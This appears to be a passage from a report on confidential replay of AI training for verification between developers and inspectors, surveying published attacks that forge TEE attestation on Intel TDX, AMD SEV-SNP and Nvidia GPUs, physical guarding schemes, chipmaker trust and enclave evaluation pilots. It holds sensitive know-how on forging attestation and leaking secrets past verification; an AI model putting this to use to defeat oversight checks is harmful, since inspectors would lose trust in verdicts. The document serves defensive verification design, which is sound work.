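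Researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed the attack in September 2026. It works against TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that it is the first attack of this type to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX machine.

On TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory as plaintext and then restored the original state. The machine's attestation still looked normal, so checking the debug field would not have revealed the attack. They also started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with a trusted machine's. The CPU then issued a valid report containing the false measurement.

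DDRop is a particular problem for a replay because the false report comes from the recorded machine itself, so only physical security can prevent it. The parties can notice a quote forged with a key from another server because it carries the wrong machine identity.

TDX has an optional mode called cryptographic integrity, which would block the debug-mode attack but not the false measurement. The parties should turn it on anyway if their server supports it. The researchers told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing, but it is unclear whether either company plans a fix.

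### Why Intel and AMD do not plan to fix TEE.fail

Intel says in its announcement that TEE.fail does not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It lists the affected platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks.

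This position fits a replay badly, because the party that guards the building may be the one with a reason to cheat.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change how the CPU encrypts memory, so servers affected by TEE.fail will stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use. *TEE Anchor* calls waiting for a robust hardware fix "not realistic as of 2026". Intel did not issue a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known security flaw, so the parties cannot expect the firmware status in a quote to warn them about TEE.fail.

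Intel has published a standard that lets a data centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular CPU. According to the forum post, the tools for using it had not yet shipped. The operator's signature would also mean little to an inspector who suspects the operator.

### Software attacks on SEV-SNP

Four attacks published in 2026 let someone who controls the host forge AMD attestation reports without opening the case.

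Three of the attacks exploit the Infinity Fabric, the network that carries data between the parts of an AMD processor. *Fabricked* (2026) describes how the host can misdirect data during start-up, which corrupts the table that records who owns each memory page. The researchers then forged attestation reports and ran a victim's virtual machine in debug mode, and none of SEV-SNP's mechanisms detected it. The attack gives the host full read and write access to protected memory, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

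*BreakFAST* (2026) reports the same two results on Zen 4 and Zen 5, AMD's recent server designs. The exploits worked every time and took 1 to 25 milliseconds. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack that corrupts the fabric's routing. The processor's start-up checks still pass, but critical memory protections are left off, so the host can read and change a virtual machine's memory or forge its report.

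The fourth attack concerns the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors, called Milan, which was the first to support SEV-SNP. Each AMD processor signs its reports with a key that depends on its firmware version. The keys come from a chain of hashes:

sᵥ₋₁ = H(sᵥ)

Here sᵥ is the secret for firmware version v, and H is a hash function. Anyone with the secret for one version can compute those for older versions but not for newer ones, so an attacker who breaks into old firmware should not be able to pass it off as an update. Every secret in the chain is derived from a root seed fixed in the chip.

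In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted this seed from a Milan processor using only software. They could then sign valid reports for any firmware version, including future ones. AMD acknowledged the flaw that gave them initial access and published a security brief about it in May 2026. An update can't repair a chip whose seed has already leaked, because the keys for all later versions come from the same seed. The parties should therefore not use Milan for a replay.

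As of late 2026, it is uncertain whether AMD's current firmware for its newer processors closes all the attack routes through the Infinity Fabric. Firmware updates can usually fix flaws that software can exploit, so the parties should read AMD's latest security bulletins and require the attestation report to show the newest firmware version.

Intel's TDX currently looks like the better choice against an attacker who has only software access, but it has no advantage against one who can open the case. Researchers have found software flaws in TDX too, but no one appears to have published a way to forge attestation on an up-to-date TDX machine using software alone.

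### Leaks through timing and shared hardware

Some attacks reveal secrets without giving the attacker control of the virtual machine. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on an AMD server can recover data that a protected virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. AMD assigned the flaw a CVE number. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered both attacks in November but attributed forged attestation only to Mior.

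TDXRay is an attack on Intel's TDX that lets the host trace which parts of its memory a virtual machine uses, according to AMD's *TDXRay*. The researchers used such a trace to recover prompts to a language model while the CPU was splitting them into tokens. Training text could leak in the same way, so a developer should convert its text to tokens before sending it to the enclave. AMD recommends software whose memory use and timing do not depend on secrets, and says the researchers' paper reveals no new flaws in AMD products.

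Connections to an enclave can also leak. The TU Dresden researchers who found relay attacks on these connections tested seven ways of tying attestation to the encryption, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). At least one affected product received a high-severity CVE. In a replay, encrypting the file keys with p still protects them, as long as the quote is genuine.

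### What outside researchers found in Nvidia's system

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, produced the most detailed independent account of Nvidia's confidential mode. They traced Nvidia's open-source drivers on an H100, intercepted calls from the closed software and compared what they saw with the company's patents. From this they reconstructed how the GPU starts up, creates its keys and proves its identity. They also identified six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU and looked for weaknesses in each.

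| Route | What the host can learn or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | It can read the headers, and reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The time they take reveals roughly how large they are |
| Reports of memory faults | It can see when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory | It can read and change part of a command queue, but signatures should block altered commands |
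| Erasing of GPU memory | It can read the commands and falsify the signal that erasing has finished |
| Ordinary CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

None of these weaknesses gave the researchers a model's weights or let them choose the result of a calculation. A developer who dropped or repeated commands during a replay would probably cause a crash or a mismatch, not a false "pass". The false signal about erasing memory matters mainly when the GPU passes to another user, and a GPU reset should wipe the memory first.

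Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team. They recommended encrypting the exposed headers and queue positions and hiding the timing differences. Their paper does not report that Nvidia has done either. It mentions one related improvement in newer drivers, which use separate keys for the commands that erase memory. The older driver reused a key that also protected other commands. Gu and colleagues do not describe the change as a response to their findings.

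Because the firmware is closed, outsiders cannot confirm whether the control processor checks its inputs for malicious commands, or why the GPU's security processor can decrypt messages but not encrypt its replies. The largest gap is still CUDA, whose protection of the weights and training data outsiders can only infer.

The study also covered only one GPU at a time, with drivers from the 550 and 570 series. No comparable study of Blackwell appears to exist, so the lack of a published break may partly reflect how little outsiders have been able to examine.

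### Rowhammer and shared GPUs

Rowhammer is an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Rowhammer attack called GPUThor affects Nvidia workstation GPUs. The attack casts doubt on Nvidia's earlier advice that users protect themselves with error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair small errors.

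The 2026 Rowhammer attacks on GPUs targeted cards with GDDR6 memory. The H100, H200, B200 and B300 use HBM, which has a different physical design, so the results don't establish whether these GPUs are vulnerable. The RTX PRO 6000 calls for more caution because its memory is closely related to GDDR6.

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the GPU. The host cannot do this during a replay, because the GPU is assigned to the virtual machine, but the developer's hidden training code can. If HBM proved vulnerable, the developer might use that code to try to corrupt the inspector's comparison. The replay program can reduce this risk by stopping the training code and then comparing the weights on the CPU.

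*PAGE404* (2026) describes leaks between users who share a GH200, which combines an Nvidia CPU and a Hopper GPU. One user could learn about another's work even when Nvidia's software had divided the GPU between them. The attack does not break confidential mode, and a replay avoids it if nobody else uses the GPU.

### Effects on the developer and the inspector

In the table, an attack that forges attestation counts as a threat to both parties, because it can lead the developer to release its keys and the inspector to accept a false verdict. "Host control" means control of the software outside the virtual machine.

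| Attack | Access needed | Hardware | Exposes the developer's secrets? | Falsifies the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Host control and physical access; under $1,000 | Intel TDX and SGX on DDR5 | Yes | Yes |
| TEE.fail | The same | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Yes, by extracting keys | Not shown |
| WireTap | Physical access; about $1,000 | Intel SGX on DDR4 | Yes, but not with TDX | Yes, but not with TDX |
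| Battering RAM | Physical access; under $50 | Intel SGX on DDR4 | Yes, but not with TDX | Yes, but not with TDX |
| DDRop | Host control and one brief visit; $159 in parts | Intel TDX | Yes | Yes |
| DDRop | The same | AMD SEV-SNP | Unclear | Possibly, by making the program use old data |
| Fabricked, BreakFAST and Mior | Host control | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes | Yes |
| Extraction of the root seed | Host control | AMD EPYC Milan | Yes | Yes |
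| SKYFALL | Host control | AMD SEV-SNP | Yes, in part | Not shown |
| TDXRay | Host control | Intel TDX | Yes, in part | No |
| Diverted connections | A compromised machine and control of the connection | Any TEE that relies on the flawed protocols | Yes, unless the developer encrypts the keys with p | Not shown |
| Weaknesses found by Gu and colleagues | Host control | Nvidia H100 | Only sizes, timing and command headers | Not shown |
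| GPUThor | A program running on the GPU | Nvidia workstation GPUs | Not shown for HBM | Not shown for HBM |
| PAGE404 | A program on the same machine | Nvidia GH200 shared between users | Only if others share the GPU | No |

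## Deciding who holds the machine and whether an enclave is enough

Because enclaves are weak against physical attacks, where the replay machine is kept matters at least as much as which GPU it uses. The parties can put it at the developer's site, the inspector's site, or a site that both guard.

### At the developer's site

If the developer holds the machine, its secret weights, data and code face little extra danger because they are already in its own data centres. The inspector bears nearly all the risk, which is that the machine reports a false "pass".

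The inspector can reduce this risk even if it can't make the machine impossible to break into. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be tamper-evident, meaning an intruder may get in but leaves a trace. He compares this to the standard the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies in nuclear inspections.

Tamper evidence works well here because a false verdict does no harm until the inspector accepts it. The inspector can seal the server, leave cameras running, and examine the seals and footage after the replay. If someone has broken a seal, the inspector discards the verdict and repeats the replay on another machine.

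A developer that expected a "fail" might break the seals every time, so the parties need to limit repeats. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The parties could treat repeated tampering the same way.

### At the inspector's site

Tamper evidence protects the developer much less when the inspector holds the machine. A broken seal may show that someone has copied the weights, but the developer cannot get the copy back. To prevent the theft, the developer would have to send its own guards, so both parties would be guarding the site.

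The inspector could also make an honest segment fail, for example by disturbing the server's memory during the replay. The developer should therefore have the right to a second replay on a machine elsewhere.

The inspector's site is convenient because one laboratory can serve many developers and the inspector knows the history of every machine in it. But a laboratory that handles several companies' best models would attract outside thieves.

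### The trusted cluster

At a jointly guarded site, each party protects against the attack it fears. Baker and colleagues describe a trusted cluster that works this way without relying on an enclave.

1. The inspector supplies the chips and other equipment, secures them and operates them. This gives it confidence in the calculation.
2. The developer controls an outer room around the equipment. It blocks cables and radio signals, possibly with a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that stops radio waves.
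3. The developer supervises the inspector's operators and checks that their screens show only what the parties agreed.
4. The developer limits how much information leaves. If it knows which tests the inspector will run, it can predict some of the output and check the content as well as the size.
5. The developer makes sure that the operators do not carry out storage devices when they leave.

Someone could still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues point out that developers already accept this risk in their own data centres.

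The parties also need to agree on what happens to the equipment afterwards. The developer will not want it to leave the room because it may still hold traces of the weights, while the inspector may want to examine it for tampering. One solution is for the inspector to examine it inside the room, and then for both parties to watch as every part that can store data is destroyed.

Staffing one guard post at the site around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time guards, and each party needs its own post. But replaying the 22 segments in the earlier example takes only about four days, so a temporary site might need guards for only a few weeks, including installation and removal.

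The inspector could be a third party instead of a rival government. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer may trust a third party more, since it has less reason to steal. However, a new international body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As a compromise, they suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries for some of the work.

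| | Enclave at a site one party controls | Trusted cluster without an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Protected servers and somewhat slower training steps | Ordinary servers, a shielded room and two sets of guards |
| Set-up time | Short, because cloud companies already rent out protected GPUs | Longer, and possibly years between rival states |
| What the developer must trust | The chipmakers, the agreed program and the enclave's resistance to attack | Its own guards and shielding, and the agreed program |
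| What the inspector must trust | The chipmakers and the secrecy of the CPU's signing keys | Its own suppliers, operators and guards |
| How failure would show | Possibly not at all | A broken seal, an intruder on camera or an unexpected signal; a bribed guard might leave no trace |

The estimate of years is rough. Scher and Thiergart list mutually trusted data centres among the mechanisms that need an early start, and say that most of the methods they survey need years of research.

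### Whether guarding makes the enclave unnecessary

If guards let only the verdict leave the room, encrypting the memory inside may seem pointless. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that greater physical access can often substitute for advanced verification technology.

Leaving confidential mode off would also make a replay easier. The switches could add up gradients as they did in the original run, which would remove one cause of mismatches. Network cards could write directly to GPU memory, so replaying a model across several servers would be much simpler. The parties could use GPUs that have no confidential mode, and would not need Nvidia's or Intel's attestation services.

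Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, extend this idea to the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Their gateway contains no processor that both sides must trust. The inspector's processor computes hashes of the traffic and sends them out over an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light, gives the developer a copy of everything sent, so the developer can check that only hashes reach the inspector.

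Someone could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes, so a device controlled by the developer releases them on a fixed schedule. The inspector uses another splitter to check that this device has not changed them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each party commits to its own number before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two so that neither party can choose the result.

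A replay room could use the same arrangement for its verdict. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the gateway, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. They also assume that someone else has solved the physical monitoring. Information could leave a building through radio, power lines or heat, and the researchers doubt that anyone can block all of it.

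The reason to keep the enclave is that the guards might fail. Suppose an operator with administrator rights smuggles a storage device past the developer's search. On an ordinary server, the operator could copy the weights onto it in minutes, and the guards could easily miss the theft. With an enclave, the operator would also have to break the CPU's protection, which usually means attaching hardware to the memory in view of the cameras. The guards prevent physical attacks of this kind, which enclaves resist poorly.

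The enclave is therefore worth adding when a segment fits on one server, because the slowdown is small. The case for leaving it out is stronger when the replay runs across many servers. Either way, the parties should guard the room as if the enclave did not exist, because adding one makes the replay less safe only if they guard the room less as a result.

### Doubts about security features in AI chips

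Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, give several reasons to doubt that the security features of current AI chips would stop a state.

Secure hardware has a mixed record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. But some products have improved. The iPhone, for example, has become much harder to unlock with publicly known methods.

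Chipmakers also commission little outside testing. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Nvidia said at the time that it had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security.

The supply chain is another risk, because the inspector may not trust the companies that design and manufacture the chip. Many hardware flaws are also permanent, so fixing them means replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

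The physical attacks published since then support these doubts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) also lists protection against physical attacks by states among the open problems.

One reply is that a replay needs only a few machines. At the same price, the GPUs for ten eight-GPU servers would cost $2.4 million, so the inspector could afford to replace them all if someone found a serious flaw. Baker and colleagues add that an inspector running its own cluster can choose CPUs and network chips from suppliers it trusts, defend against known attacks, and perhaps have a small number of corrected chips made.

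This reply is convincing for a guarded cluster but less so for an enclave. An inspector can easily replace ten servers, but only with others on the market, which have the same weakness in their memory encryption. The small size of a replay cluster mainly makes it easier to guard.

### When the chipmaker may take sides

The companies whose keys vouch for an enclave, Nvidia and either Intel or AMD, are all American.

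A Chinese inspector checking an American developer may fear that the US government could order Nvidia and Intel to help the developer. Intel could certify a false signing key, which would make the enclave's "pass" worthless. If an American inspector checks a Chinese developer, the developer may fear that the chipmakers could sign firmware that leaks its weights. No evidence has emerged that either company has done either of these things, but a state could hardly rule them out.

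Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the chip designers that have built or announced a form of confidential computing. But switching from Nvidia to Huawei would give an American party the same doubts about Huawei's keys that a Chinese party has about Nvidia's.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could revoke the chipmaker's authority to approve firmware and give it to someone else. They also suggest that the parties could emulate the start-up together to work out the correct firmware measurements, instead of accepting the chipmaker's list. Neither step would rule out a flaw in the chip itself, and Nvidia's current GPUs do not appear to let an owner replace the company's keys.

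### Open designs, tear-downs and other makers' chips

Open designs let both parties look for hidden functions, which is easiest in software. Baker and colleagues report that some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code, while Linux has millions. One security expert they interviewed thought such a hypervisor would suit high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

Open hardware is less developed. Open designs exist for the small security circuit that starts a chip and checks its firmware, but the inspector would have to confirm that the circuit really controls the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026, but a profile is several steps away from a chip that can replay training.

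A tear-down checks whether a chip matches its design. A laboratory removes the chip's layers one at a time and scans each with an electron microscope. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest scanning different layers on separate copies at the same time. The inspector then has to compare the scans with the circuit plan and check that the plan contains no backdoor. For an Nvidia GPU, this would require the company to disclose much of its design.

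A tear-down destroys the chip, so an inspector can tear down only a sample. If one of the 80 GPUs in a cluster contains a hidden circuit and the inspector tears down eight at random, the chance of finding it is 10 percent. Tear-downs work better against a backdoor built into every chip, because any sample would contain it.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for checking how chips are made in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They concluded that no method is sufficient alone and recommended combining several defences. According to Cankaya and colleagues' account of the review, possible attacks include changing the chemical treatment of individual transistors and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside the package.

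The parties could also repeat the replay on another maker's hardware. Baker and colleagues say this could expose backdoors that the suppliers have not coordinated. But a government that controls both suppliers could coordinate their backdoors, so running the replay on Nvidia and AMD chips would not reassure a Chinese inspector much. The inspector would also have to accept larger differences between the original and replayed results, unless the original run used a method designed to give identical results on both makers' chips.

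Repeating the replay on more machines helps only the inspector. Each additional machine receives the developer's weights and could leak them, so the developer should agree to repeats only if the machines are in a guarded room.

Alternatively, a trusted computer could emulate the suspect GPU in software. An expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes roughly 10,000 times as much computation. Emulating a 14-second training step would then take as much computing as 39 hours of ordinary training, so emulation is practical only for spot checks.

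An easier precaution is to keep the recorded result away from the suspect GPUs. The server would receive only the starting checkpoint, the data and the code. A separate, simple computer that the inspector trusts would then hash the weights the server produced and compare the hash with the commitment. A backdoored GPU could not just return the expected weights, because it would not have them.

The developer might try to hide the expected weights in the training data, but they would not fit. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 1,000 steps of text come to about 16 GB, or less than two bits per weight. The inspector would also have to limit the size of the code file. Nobody appears to have tested this precaution, and it would not stop hidden code from training on undeclared data.

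### The nearest field trials

No one appears to have publicly tested confidential replay of training between two organisations. The closest trials tested finished models.

In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) ran a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for working with private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the pilot worked.

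1. Anthropic and the institute each put their files on their own server, along with made-up files in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test program using the made-up files.
3. Both organisations reviewed the program and signed it.
4. They checked the attestation of an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which had an AMD CPU with SEV-SNP and an H100. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the attestation services.
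5. The enclave received the real files over an encrypted connection, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

The test was tiny. It used GPT-2, a small public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run.

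The pilot was still far from replaying training. The enclave ran the model without computing gradients or updating weights, and it had no earlier record to compare with the result. Both sides could see the program and the model's design, whereas in a replay the developer wants to keep its training code secret. Neither side had a reason to cheat. The pilot is most useful as evidence that two organisations can agree on a program and run it in an enclave neither has to control.

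OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes an August 2026 trial with real secrets, in which the Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 pilot had not met the goal of testing with real secrets because its files were public.

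The August trial ran on Google's own cloud, so Google both owned the model and operated the machines (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). This resembles a replay at the developer's site, where the outside party relies on the enclave to protect it from the developer. The arrangement was reasonable for protecting test questions, but a state checking a rival would need stronger protection.

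Another test used calculations somewhat closer to those in training. Tinfoil (2026) reports that Pour Demain, a Brussels policy organisation, used enclaves to run tools that examine a model's internal activity and measured an overhead of 33 to 38 percent. Pour Demain's proposed system also lets auditors compute gradients with respect to the model's input. This requires a backward pass, as training does, but does not change the weights.

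### Choosing an arrangement

The physical security a replay needs depends on what a cheater would lose if caught. A company that tampers with a regulator's machine risks prosecution, and the employees who help could report the tampering. In a contractual audit, the two companies can use a cloud provider that has no stake in the result. A state can protect its own attackers from prosecution, so an enclave alone is not enough between rival states.

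| Situation | Where to put the machine | Is an enclave enough? | Physical security | Trust in chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulator | The developer's site | Usually, if the inspector seals and records the machine | Seals, cameras and unannounced visits | Usually acceptable |
| Contractual audit | A cloud provider independent of both companies | Usually, unless the model is valuable enough to justify a physical attack | The provider's own guards, and a contract that names the machine | Usually acceptable |
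| Rival states | A jointly guarded site | No, but it is a useful second barrier | Guards from both sides, a shielded room and no outside connection | Assume that they may help their own government; compare results on a separate computer and repeat some segments on other makers' chips |
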